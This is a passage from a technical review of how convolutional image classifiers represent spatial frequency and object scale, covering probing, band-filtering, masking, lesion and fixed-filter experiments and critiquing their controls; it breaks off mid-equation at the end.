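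A linear readout of brightness would then predict the lowest band's share quite well. It would also predict the other shares to some extent, because a larger share for the lowest band leaves less for the rest. This fits the results, in which accessibility is about 0.4 to 0.6 in the lowest band and roughly half that in the next. Training a probe on average brightness alone would test this explanation.

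The rise towards the intermediate layer may not need learned features either. If a kernel has frequency response $H(f)$ and the image has power $P(f)$, the average of the kernel's squared output over all positions is

$$\sum_f |H(f)|^2\, P(f),$$

which is linear in the image's power at each frequency. A layer of random kernels, followed by squaring and averaging, would therefore make much of the band energy readable by a linear probe, at least for bands that the kernels are large enough to distinguish. Kitessa and Zhao interpret the rise as early transformer blocks combining information across patches. They did not test untrained models, which could show how much of it comes from nonlinearity alone.

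### Reading the size of an object

Studies of convolutional networks have probed a related property, the size of an object in the picture. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, took photographs with a box drawn around a single object and used

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{area of box}}{\text{area of image}}}$$

as the target. They recorded a deep layer of InceptionV3, averaged each of its 1,280 response maps over position, and fitted the regression to 220 photographs of albatrosses. A lasso penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, left about 40 maps, or 3%. These explained 84% of the variance in size among new albatross photographs, as much as all 1,280 maps did.

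Forty maps are enough to predict size. The other 1,240 may also contain information about size, because when several maps carry the same signal, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest.

Andrearczyk and colleagues recognise that averaging over position creates a confound, because a larger bird covers more of a map and so raises the average response of any bird detector. They argue that a probe relying only on this effect would fail on other objects, which excite different detectors. The albatross probe still explained 75% of the variance for kites (the birds) and 56% for racing cars. This argument is good but incomplete, because the average response of a map that detects background would fall as any kind of object covered more of the background.

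A follow-up by Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, measured how this information changes with depth in InceptionV3. Size was unreadable in the first three modules, most readable in a late one ($R^2 = 0.84$) and unreadable again just before the output. $R^2$ is the share of variance explained, and it falls below zero when a probe does worse than guessing the average. Probes of an untrained network, and probes fitted to shuffled sizes, explained almost none of the variance at any depth. Graziani and colleagues concluded that the network learns to represent size and then discards it, and that size is unreadable in the early modules because their receptive fields are too small.

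The early failure may come from the regression instead. Without a penalty, fitting $p$ features to $n$ images multiplies the unexplained variance on new images by about

$$1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1} .$$

The albatross class provided about 309 training images, and the first three modules have 256, 288 and 288 channels, so the inflation factor is about 6 for the first module and 15 for the other two. Shuffled sizes are unrelated to the activations, so their $R^2$ should be about −5, −14 and −14. The measured values were −5.8, −20 and −21, with wide uncertainty. With true sizes, the values were much higher, at −0.7, −2.4 and −3.1. Dividing out the inflation suggests that an ideal linear probe would explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in size even in these early modules. This estimate assumes Gaussian features and no penalty, but it casts doubt on the claim that size only becomes readable in the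 middle of the network.

Graziani and colleagues also found that a probe can detect information that no layer has learned. They showed the network white noise at different image sizes, and a probe fitted to five of these images predicted the size of 20 others almost perfectly. The probe failed when they excluded positions affected by padding, the zeros that convolutional layers add around an image, because it had been relying on the edges of the feature map. Experiments that enlarge or shrink images therefore have to keep the input the same size in pixels.

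### Frequencies that survive downsampling

A different kind of test trains the network to report frequency. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) generated noisy 32-pixel images of waves with random phases, and the network had to identify which of 400 combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency each image contained. Each halving of an image's width and height divides the number of distinguishable combinations by four, so two halvings leave 25 groups of 16 indistinguishable combinations. Guessing within the correct group would give about 6% accuracy.

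A small ResNet that halves resolution twice reached 99.2% accuracy, although more than half of the frequency components in its downsampled maps were aliased. Adding channels, but not layers, helped with noisier images. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that redundancy between channels preserves information that any single channel loses.

For example, in one dimension, keeping only every second sample makes waves of 1/8 and 3/8 of a cycle per pixel identical. But if a low-pass kernel sends the first wave to one channel and a high-pass kernel sends the second to another, the active channel identifies the wave. Orthogonal wavelets work the same way, since their detail bands are also aliased.

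In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, Ribeiro and Schön found aliasing in roughly half of the channels' components, and most of these combined several original frequencies rather than coming from just one. Individual channels in that network therefore do not separate frequencies as cleanly as a wavelet transform does. The aliasing doesn't appear to hurt classification, since correctly and incorrectly classified images had almost identical amounts of it.

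### Controls for a convolutional replication

Repeating Kitessa and Zhao's measurements on a convolutional network would be straightforward, but the scores would need several comparisons before they meant much.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An untrained copy of the network | Whether architecture and nonlinearity are enough |
| Raw pixels, and squared outputs of random filters | Whether the network adds anything to a simple transformation of the image |
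| All layers projected to the same length and scaled to the same variance | Whether a layer scores well because it is wide or has large activations |
| The object's class as the only input | Whether the probe reads the class rather than the spectrum |
| One band's share, with the spectrum's steepness held constant | Whether the layer distinguishes bands or only sharp images from blurred ones |

Raw pixels alone would be too weak a baseline, because a linear probe on pixels fails for the same reason as a linear probe on the first stage of a transformer. Matching the length of the baseline's feature vector to that of the activations matters more in convolutional networks than in these transformers, whose tokens keep the same length from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, the number of channels grows from 256 after the first stage of residual blocks to 2,048 after the last.

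Class is probably the most serious confound in late layers. Photographs of aeroplanes contain a lot of smooth sky and those of lawnmowers contain a lot of grass, so a layer that encoded only the class could predict a typical spectrum for each. If class accounted for a quarter of the variance in a band's share, a perfect readout of class would reach a correlation of 0.5, close to what Kitessa and Zhao found in the last layers. Measuring the correlation within each class would remove this effect, but 10,000 images across ImageNet's 1,000 classes give only about ten per class. Using 100 images from each of 100 classes would work better.

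A replication should also subtract average brightness before windowing, keep the input size fixed and record many layers. To test whether bands occupy separate channels, it would have to report which channels each band's probe relies on and whether probes for different bands share any.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a perfect score in such a replication would not show that the network uses band energy. Graziani and colleagues, for example, cut InceptionV3 off at the layer where object size was most readable and retrained it to estimate the area of cell nuclei in tissue images. The average error fell from 82 to 55 pixels. Information from that layer is evidently useful for a new task, but the original classifier may have ignored it.

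Finding out requires changing the activations. If a probe reads band energy along the direction $w$, one can remove that direction,

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{|w|^2}\, w ,$$

pass $z'$ through the remaining layers and measure the change in the output. Removing random directions of equal variance shows how much damage to expect from any such change. Neither Kitessa and Zhao nor Graziani and colleagues ran this test. Filtering bands out of the input image answers a different question, because it removes the information before any layer can represent it.

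Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, intervened on channels that respond to one feature at two sizes. Longon looked for channels in which the input to a residual block responds to a small version of a feature, the block's own output responds to a larger version, and their sum responds about equally to both. About 18% of channels in each of two middle blocks met these criteria. The criteria rely on synthetic images, and Longon does not report how many channels of an untrained network would meet them.

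He then replaced these channels' activations with their average values and measured accuracy on photographs enlarged by varying amounts. He did the same to equal numbers of comparison channels, chosen where possible so that replacing their activations reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs at least as much. Replacing the selected channels' activations reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs disproportionately at every enlargement tested. The effect was small, but it suggests that the network uses these channels to handle changes in size. They do this by adding two scales together, whereas a pyramid would keep them separate.

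## Removing frequency bands from the input image

A simpler kind of intervention leaves the network alone and changes the image. A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Take the Fourier transform of each test image, which gives the amplitude and phase of every wave in it.
2. Multiply by a mask that is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the frequencies to remove.
3. Transform back to pixels.
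4. Classify the filtered images and compare the accuracy with that on the originals.

A researcher can also add noise to one band instead of removing it, which measures something different. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by a weighted sum over bands, $s = \sum_k w_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is $m_k$ for cats and $-m_k$ for dogs. Removing band $k$ lowers a cat's score by $w_k m_k$. Adding noise of standard deviation $n$ to the band leaves the average score unchanged but adds a random error of size $w_k n$. Removing a band therefore measures its weight times its signal, while adding noise measures only its weight.

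Removing a band and adding noise to it can have very different effects. Suppose a coarse band has a signal of 1 and a weight of 1, and a fine band has a signal of 1/8 and a weight of 8, the pattern that Chowers and Weiss predict for a fully whitened first layer. Removing either band lowers the output by 1. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 adds an error of 0.25 through the coarse band and 2 through the fine band, and an error of 2 is as large as the output from both bands combined.

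Removing a band may not hurt accuracy if another band carries the same evidence, so it is worth testing each band both alone and removed from the image. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) does both while comparing networks with brain scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones by 0.033 when the image contains only the coarsest band, but worse by 0.021 when that band is removed.

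### Choices that change the answer

A mask that drops suddenly from 1 to 0 separates frequencies perfectly but leaves ripples beside every edge in the image. At a sharp step, the overshoot is about 9% of the step's height. A network might then fail because of the ripples rather than the missing band. Smooth masks avoid most of the ripples. *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies in scene-selective visual cortex*, a study of people, uses gradual Butterworth filters for this reason.

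Smooth masks overlap. The "octave" bands in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* are differences between Gaussian blurs whose half-amplitude points are an octave apart. Each band passes at most 47% of a wave's amplitude and is 1.9 octaves wide at half that peak.

Band widths matter because photographs hold about equal energy in each octave. In a 32-pixel image whose power falls as $1/f^2$, the bands 1–4, 4–8, 8–12 and 12–16 cycles per image hold about 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the energy. If accuracy falls most when the lowest band is removed, that may only be because the image has lost half its energy, which lowers its contrast by about 29%.

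One remedy is to equalise contrast. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, found that choices about filtering and display could drastically change how people performed, and they argue for normalising the contrast of the filtered images jointly. Another remedy is to weaken each band just enough that every filtered image differs from its original by the same amount. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) does this, though it tests multimodal language models rather than convolutional networks. In the 32-pixel example, deleting the highest band changes the image as much as cutting the lowest band's amplitude by just under half.

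The right choice is to keep each frequency band at its natural energy when testing what a network uses in ordinary photographs, and to give all bands equal energy when testing which frequencies it responds to most strongly.

It also matters which images the network saw in training.

| Trained on | Tested on | What high accuracy would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | One band | This network can manage with that band alone |
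| One band | The same band | The band holds enough information to learn the task |
| One band | Whole images | What the network learned from the band works on ordinary pictures |

### The experiments of 2019

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30% when low-pass filtering left only globs of colour, and 50% when high-pass filtering left detail that people could barely see. A milder low-pass filter removed all horizontal and vertical frequencies above 22 cycles per image, discarding 96% of the Fourier coefficients, but a ResNet-50 still reached 70.8%, compared with 76.2% without filtering. Both coarse and fine bands therefore hold enough information to classify many photographs, though a network trained on unfiltered images may use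 them differently.

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies networks are sensitive to by adding one wave at a time to each image, always with the same total energy. They plotted the error rate against the wave's frequency and direction in a Fourier heat map. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves cut its accuracy below 30%, though their root-mean-square strength was only 7% of the brightness range. Training with random noise made the network less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest.

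A heat map of this kind is biased toward showing weakness at high frequencies. Amplitudes in photographs fall roughly as $1/f$, so a wave of fixed strength is about 30 times as strong, relative to the photograph's own content, at 30 cycles per image as at 1 cycle.

The spectrum of a disturbance also doesn't fully determine its effect. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as artificial fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy on fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Noise can match fog's power at each frequency and still differ from it in how the waves line up.

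Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave the best-known examples of reliance on fine detail. They split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts with a sharp circular mask at 12 cycles per image, then gave both to a ResNet-18 trained on whole images. In eight examples, the network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked almost identical to the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, which people could barely make out.

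Wang, Wu and colleagues selected those eight images, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. Ripples from the sharp mask may also have contributed to the results. A broader test ran an object detector on 5,000 photographs, with a cut-off of 128. The standard detection score was 35.6% for the original photographs, 27.5% for their low-frequency parts and 10.7% for their high-frequency parts. Coarse structure was much more useful overall, although some objects in 1,684 of the photographs scored better without the fine detail.

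Researchers have also trained networks on one part of the frequency range and tested them on whole images. Networks trained on frequencies up to 4 cycles per image reached 62% accuracy, while those trained only on frequencies above 12 cycles per image reached 10%, which is chance. The second group never received low frequencies in training and so could not learn to ignore them, yet low frequencies hold most of the energy in the test images. Their low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that fine detail is uninformative.

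Later work has questioned whether reliance on fine detail is a defect. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. No frequency preference predicted performance across all their tests, but a preference for high frequencies was associated with better generalisation. The preferences also depend on the data, as the theory of Godfrey and colleagues predicts.

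### Critical-band masking

Researchers studying hearing developed critical-band masking to find which frequencies a listener uses. The experimenter adds noise to one frequency band at a time and measures how much noise it takes to impair performance. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 14 people and 76 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

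They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide bands, which correspond to the levels of a Laplacian pyramid. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, converted it to a sensitivity from 0 to 4, and fitted a Gaussian curve across the bands. If the curve's standard deviation is $\sigma$ octaves, its width at half height is

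$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma .$$

The frequency band for people was 1.00 octave wide, and they were most sensitive between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Every network had a wider band, from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is a tiny change to an image, chosen to make the network misclassify it, and adversarial training adds such altered images to the training set.

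Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias, the tendency to classify a picture by its outline when outline and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin. Width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. Some evidence suggests that the input's frequencies affect shape bias directly. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), giving a vision transformer low-pass-filtered images raises its shape bias and makes its errors more like people's.

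Among adversarially trained networks, the same three properties explained 66% of the variation in adversarial robustness, but the more robust networks had wider bands, further from the human width. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band might improve robustness, but their correlation does not support this.

The fixed threshold may also exaggerate some widths. A network that scores 90% without noise has to lose 40 points to reach 50%, while one that scores 55% has to lose only five. Weak noise in a band that the second network barely uses could be enough to do this, so its measured band would look wide. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images, which makes them the most likely to be affected. Their version of the test divides each accuracy by the accuracy without noise, and scores all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many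 of the earlier correlations between biases and generalisation disappeared when they held the architecture fixed.

### Networks trained with brain recordings

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a preference for particular frequencies makes networks robust. The study began with seven networks, each trained to classify photographs while matching the activity of one region of the human visual cortex. The regions ranged from V1 to the temporal-occipital area, a late stage of visual processing. Networks guided by later regions were more robust. Four control networks had no guidance, random guidance or recordings paired with the wrong images.

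Shao and colleagues used the adversarial changes that fooled each network to measure which frequencies it relied on. An attack with a fixed budget should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, so analyzing the attack's spectrum is more like testing the network with added noise than with frequencies removed. They computed the share of the attack's power in each of six frequency bands and compared it with robustness across ten networks, excluding the unguided reference network.

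| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

These figures may overstate how well the band that people use explains robustness. The shares sum to one, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere, and both measurements come from similar attacks.

Shao and colleagues then tried to create the preference directly. They trained ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes, replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with partly scrambled versions. Scrambling kept the amplitude of every wave but randomised the phases outside a chosen band, which destroys edges and shapes at those frequencies. One set of networks was trained on images with the human band intact, and three other sets on images with different ranges of low frequencies intact. The researchers ran the training five times for each condition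 and tested the networks on ordinary photographs.

- Preserving the human band raised reliance on it but **lowered** robustness, and the lower proportion of scrambled images did less harm.
- Preserving low frequencies left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly.
- Preserving the human band in some images and frequencies below 3.5 cycles in others left robustness below that of ordinary networks.
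- Scrambling only the human band reduced robustness, but less than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles.

The size of the shifts is perhaps the best evidence against frequency preference as the cause of the robustness. In a comparison with matched training, two networks biased towards low frequencies shifted their reliance about two and up to four times as far as the brain-guided networks. One was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks. The other was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, even though that network's reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

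The results also depended on the choice of manipulation. When Shao and colleagues filtered the training images instead of scrambling them, part of the increase in reliance fell outside the intended bands, and robustness did not improve in any condition. They suggest that filtering removes the other frequencies from some images but does not discourage the network from using them when they are present.

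The description of the human-band mask may contain an error. The printed formula centres the mask at $\log_2 f = 4.5$, or 23 cycles per image, which is outside the band from 28 to 56. On the scale that Subramanian and colleagues used, where frequency is $1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$, a value of $\mu = 4.5$ gives 40 cycles, which is inside the band. The measured reliance did rise in the intended band, so the mistake is probably in the formula rather than the experiment.

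The same value places the peak midway between the noise bands at 28 and 56 cycles, which leaves few measurements to determine the human width. A curve one octave wide is at half its height at those two bands and close to zero at the other five, and a narrower, taller curve would fit just as well. The human band could therefore be narrower than an octave, which would increase the difference from networks.

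The correlation that Subramanian and colleagues reported still describes their networks, but the 2026 results make a causal reading much less plausible. Shao and colleagues propose that brain guidance changes how the network arranges images in its internal space, and that the frequency preference is a by-product. However, Shao and colleagues did not repeat the masking test on their own networks, so they changed which band the networks emphasised without measuring its width in the same way. Scrambling also keeps amplitudes, so a network could still use the amount of energy in the scrambled bands, which is often enough to identify a texture.

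### Classes recognised from a few frequencies

Averages over all classes can hide classes that depend on a small set of frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, call such a set a frequency shortcut. For each class in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they removed one frequency at a time, ranked the frequencies by how much each removal increased the loss, and kept the top 5% as that class's mask. They then applied each mask to every test image, whatever its class.

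A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras under the zebra mask. The mask also made it label 12% of the other images as zebras, and Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues treat high values of both rates as the sign of a shortcut. Such a shortcut can cause errors on new images. The same network labelled only 3% of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of horses as zebras, the closest available class, presumably because they lacked stripes.

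But high rates of both correct and false labels could also mean that the network defaults to one label for unusual images. With the Siamese cat frequency mask applied, a ResNet-18 trained on images with altered textures recognised 98% of Siamese cats but also gave that label to 55% of the other images. With 50 cats and 450 other images, only about one in six of its "Siamese cat" labels was correct. The ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the cats and gave the label to under 4% of the other images, which is much better evidence that a few frequencies identify the class.

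Ranking frequencies one at a time also misses redundant ones, because removing either of two equivalent frequencies does little harm. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for groups instead. They divide the spectrum into patches, try random selections of 60% of them, keep the selections with the lowest loss for a class, and repeat with smaller patches. Six rounds leave about 5% of the frequencies. With 5% of frequencies chosen this way, the ResNet-18 recognized 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen, compared with 8% and 2% when the frequencies were ranked one at a time.

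The new method made it practical to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts, which turned up in both convolutional networks and transformers. Shortcuts helped on noisy or blurred images that kept their textures, and hurt on cartoons and other renditions. In the most extreme case, the class "window screen", a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary photographs and 94% of the filtered ones.

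This method counts a class as a shortcut without checking how often other images receive its label, so it cannot rule out the even more serious possibility that the network gives that label to filtered images by default. A picture rebuilt from a scattered 5% of its frequencies can look striped or woven, so the network might classify many filtered photographs as window screens. Applying the window-screen mask to images from the other 999 classes would show whether it does.

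### Why reliance does not reveal separation

All these tests measure how the output depends on the input's frequencies, and none can establish whether a network keeps scales apart internally. Suppose a network holds several bands in separate channels, $z$, and its next layer applies weights $V$. Mix the channels with any invertible matrix $R$ and change the next weights to compensate:

$$V z = (V R^{-1})(R z).$$

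The new network gives exactly the same output as the original for every image, including filtered, noisy and scrambled ones. Its accuracy, heat map and masking curve are therefore the same too, even though its channels no longer correspond to frequency bands.

The width of the band is therefore not evidence for or against the dependence claim. A broad band could come from a pyramid whose later layers use every level, or from a network whose first kernels pass all frequencies together. The band could be narrow because the network has a single band-pass filter at its input, or because the later layers of a full pyramid ignore all levels but one.

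Combining filters can test for one strict form of separation. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the parts of an image in two bands, and $f$ the score for a class before the network converts scores to probabilities. If the network processed the bands separately and only added the results at the end, then

$$f(b_1 + b_2) - f(b_1) - f(b_2) + f(0) = 0$$

for every image. A clear departure from zero would rule out that design. It would not rule out a pyramid, because a network can keep its bands apart for many layers and then combine them nonlinearly, as the high-low frequency detectors do when they compare coarse texture with fine. Telling these cases apart requires changing the network itself.

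## Deleting network parts and replacing learned filters with fixed ones

Researchers can lesion a trained network by removing channels, kernels or whole blocks. They can also substitute fixed filters, chosen in advance, for the learned ones, usually retraining the other weights. Substitution is the stronger test because the new filters have known frequency responses.

### Lesions

In 2016 Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie deleted single residual blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet, and for most blocks the network's error on CIFAR-10 barely changed. Deleting one layer from a VGG network, which has no residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. They argued that ResNets tolerate deletion because a signal can pass through a residual block or around it. Three blocks therefore give eight paths from input to output, and deleting one block leaves four of them intact.

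Researchers learn little about scale by deleting a block from a ResNet. Blocks in the same stage work on feature maps of the same size, so a deleted block's neighbours may handle the same frequencies. Researchers also can't tell from a drop in overall accuracy which frequencies the missing block handled.

A lesion study of scale would sort channels by preferred frequency, remove one group at a time and measure the loss on images that contain a single frequency band. The sorting almost guarantees the ideal result, in which removing the fine-detail channels hurts performance on high-pass images but not on blurred ones, and removing the coarse channels does the reverse. Channels tuned to fine detail barely respond to a blurred image, so removing them can do little harm there, whatever later layers do with their output. The network might still add the two groups together one layer later, which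 only mixing channels across bands could reveal.

Redundancy can hide a channel's importance, just as it can hide a frequency's. If two channels carry the same signal and the next layer takes the larger value, removing them one at a time would make both look useless.

The opposite error, overstating a part's importance, comes from pushing activations outside their usual range. Consider a map whose values average 2 and vary by about 0.5. A blur, whose weights sum to one, keeps the average at 2, while a Gaussian derivative, whose weights sum to zero, brings it to 0. Setting the blurred channel to zero therefore shifts the next layer's input by at least four times its normal variation, but setting the derivative channel to zero leaves the average unchanged. Zeroing channels would thus exaggerate the importance of coarse ones. Longon avoids this bias by replacing each channel with its average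 activation, although the resulting combination of activations may still be unlike any the intact network produces. VGG's collapse probably has a similar cause, since deleting a layer gives the next one input of a kind it never saw in training.

Retraining the network after deleting channels corrects activations that fall outside their usual range, but the remaining channels can then learn to compensate for the missing ones. Accuracy before retraining therefore reflects how much the trained network depends on the deleted part, plus any damage from unusual activations, while accuracy after retraining shows whether the architecture can work without that part. The two measurements can differ greatly, and the same distinction applies when fixed filters replace learned ones.

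### Wavelets in the first layers

In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Edouard Oyallon and colleagues replaced the first layers of a ResNet with a scattering transform, Mallat's network of fixed wavelets. They gave fuller results in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018). Their ImageNet version used three scales and eight orientations, which give 217 outputs per colour: one average, 24 from single wavelets and 192 from pairs. With a 10-layer ResNet on top, it reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with a similar number of weights.

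On CIFAR-10 the fixed wavelets reduced accuracy more, with the hybrid reaching 93.1% and a fully learned network of similar design 95.7%. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still described a significant gap between hybrid and fully trained networks. But the wavelets helped when training data was limited to 500 CIFAR-10 images, where the hybrid reached 54.7% and the learned network 46.5%. Wavelets seem to be good enough that an ordinary network needs many images to learn better filters.

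In another version, three learned layers mixed the scattering channels at each position without using neighbouring positions, and fully connected layers then combined the positions. This network matched AlexNet, with 57.0% against 56.9%. Fixed wavelets can therefore do all the local spatial filtering for a classifier as good as AlexNet, the best available in 2012.

Each input to the first of these learned layers has a known scale and orientation, so the weights show how the network combines them. Oyallon and colleagues found that the weights vary smoothly with orientation, which means the layer pools neighbouring orientations. Their measure sums over all scales, so it doesn't show whether the layer pools neighbouring scales too, but researchers could check this directly from the same weights.

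### Wavelets in every layer

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), Guth, Ménard and colleagues used fixed wavelets throughout the network. Each layer filters every channel with one low-pass filter and four oriented wavelets, and training adjusts only the weights that mix channels. These networks reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91% for a ResNet-20. On ImageNet, their top five guesses included the correct label 89% of the time, the same as for ResNet-18. Most methods with fixed convolutional features and no learned mixing, including the plain scattering transform, stay below 83% on CIFAR-10, so much of the improvement probably comes from learning to mix channels.

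Guth, Ménard and colleagues then tested how much the individual mixing weights matter. They estimated the covariance $C$ of each layer's weights, discarded the weights and drew new ones at random from a Gaussian. A redrawn layer produces roughly the same activations as the original, but rotated, so that each new channel is a mixture of old ones. The next layer has to allow for this. If $A$ is the rotation that best aligns the new activations with the old, its weights come from a Gaussian with covariance

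$$A^{T} C A .$$

Wide CIFAR-10 networks rebuilt in this way scored 85% accuracy, or 89% after retraining the final classifier. They kept most of their accuracy even though the procedure preserves hardly any individual channels, so no particular channel can be essential for carrying a particular band. A search for single-band channels might find none, even though every spatial filter is a wavelet or a blur.

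At practical widths, the Gaussian model fails on ImageNet, where individual channels seem to matter more. The model also relies on fixed wavelets, because random draws from a single Gaussian can't reproduce the frequency- and orientation-selective kernels of ordinary networks.

Guth and Ménard tried a similar design with learned patterns in place of wavelets. In every layer, they froze the five leading eigenvectors of VGG's kernels and their negatives, and learned only the channel mixing. They report that this recovers most of the network's performance.

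Even with these filters frozen, the network can build a different kernel for every pair of input and output channels, as long as each kernel is a combination of the five patterns. A ReLU follows each filter, but the next mixing step can recover the filter's original output by subtracting the negative version's output from the positive version's, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$. It can then add the five recovered outputs in any proportion. With 64 channels in and out, the mixing step has 40,960 learned weights, slightly more than the 36,864 in an ordinary 3 × 3 layer.

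### Eight fixed filters in ConvNeXt V2

The most detailed results on replacing filters come from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the source of the eight "master key" filters. Babaiee and colleagues tested the extracted filters themselves, and Lindeberg and colleagues tested idealised versions built from discrete Gaussian blurs and derivatives. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Depthwise filters | Swapped in without retraining | After training |
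|---|---|---|
| Learned (original) | 83.0% | 82.79% |
| Eight extracted filters | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised filters | 65.70% | 82.55% |
| Idealised shapes with learned widths | – | 82.61% |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | – |

For the swaps without retraining, both groups replaced each learned kernel with the closest match of the form $af' + b$, where $f'$ is one of the eight filters, as in the search that found those filters. If $f'$ has a mean of zero and a length of one, then $b$ is the learned kernel's average weight and $a$ measures how strongly the kernel resembles $f'$. The swap standardised only the kernel's shape, since each kernel kept its own $a$ and $b$.

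Accuracy without retraining depends heavily on how well the new filters suit the old weights. Before selecting the eight, Babaiee and colleagues tried ten evenly spaced patterns from the same autoencoder, and ConvNeXt's accuracy fell to 1.0%. HorNet, a depthwise network with a different design, kept 66.3% with the same ten. The patterns were evidently usable, but not with ConvNeXt's other weights. The 0.1% score for random filters may also reflect a mismatch with the surrounding weights, and it does not show that a network couldn't learn to use such filters.

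The best idealised set, at 65.70%, came from matching how widely each extracted filter spreads its weight. Minimising the differences from the extracted filters' individual weights gave 61.0 to 63.8%.

Lindeberg and colleagues froze the eight filter types, trained the rest of the network for 300 epochs and averaged the results of three runs. With the idealised filters, accuracy was 0.25 percentage points lower than in the original network, a difference of about 125 of the 50,000 test images. This difference is small but clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 0.10-point loss with the extracted filters and the 0.06-point gain from learning the widths might both be due to chance. Babaiee and colleagues found similarly small losses in other networks, from 0.1 points in the smaller ConvNeXt V2 Pico to 0.5 in HorNet Tiny.

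The network benefited from earlier training in two ways, although Lindeberg and colleagues describe this as training from scratch. They chose the filter type for each channel by finding the closest match in a fully trained network, and the other weights started from a version of ConvNeXt V2 that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Their experiment therefore shows that eight standard shapes can replace the learned kernels when earlier training determines where each shape goes. Assigning the shapes randomly might work nearly as well, since shuffling kernels between layers reduced performance by only 0.7 points in the earlier transfer experiments with ConvNeXt Tiny, but that needs a separate test.

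Babaiee and colleagues treat the constant $b$ as a learnable bias when they train with frozen filters, but an ordinary bias is not a substitute for it. A constant inside the kernel adds a multiple of the local average to the output, while a bias adds the same number everywhere. For Filter 8, the constant determines whether the filter is band-pass or a blur.

The learned widths provide some evidence about scale. In the fixed idealised set, all the blurs have a width of about 0.6 pixels, and letting the widths vary widely added only those 0.06 points. The network apparently uses blurs at several scales when they are available, but hardly needs them.

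On small datasets, the frozen filters did better than learned ones, much as scattering did. Babaiee and colleagues trained the small ConvNeXt Femto on 2,040 photographs of flowers. It reached 77.7% accuracy with the eight frozen filters, 66.0% with ordinary training, and 73.2% with depthwise kernels copied from a network trained on ImageNet. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it reached 96.3% with the eight filters and 96.9% with ordinary training. The advantage on small datasets might come from the quality of the fixed filters or only from having fewer weights to fit. A test with random frozen filters would have distinguished these explanations, but Babaiee and colleagues did not train any network with them.

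### Filters frozen at random values

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025, already cited by others in 2022), Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey trained networks with spatial filters frozen at random values. They report that these networks classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs nearly as well as fully learned ones, and that the gap shrank as the networks got wider. They did not train ConvNeXt this way.

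In their ResNets, each convolution became two steps, with nine random 3 × 3 filters for every input channel followed by learned channel mixing. Let $r_{c',k}$ be the $k$th random filter on input channel $c'$, and $a_{c,c',k}$ the mixing weight from its output to output channel $c$. Then

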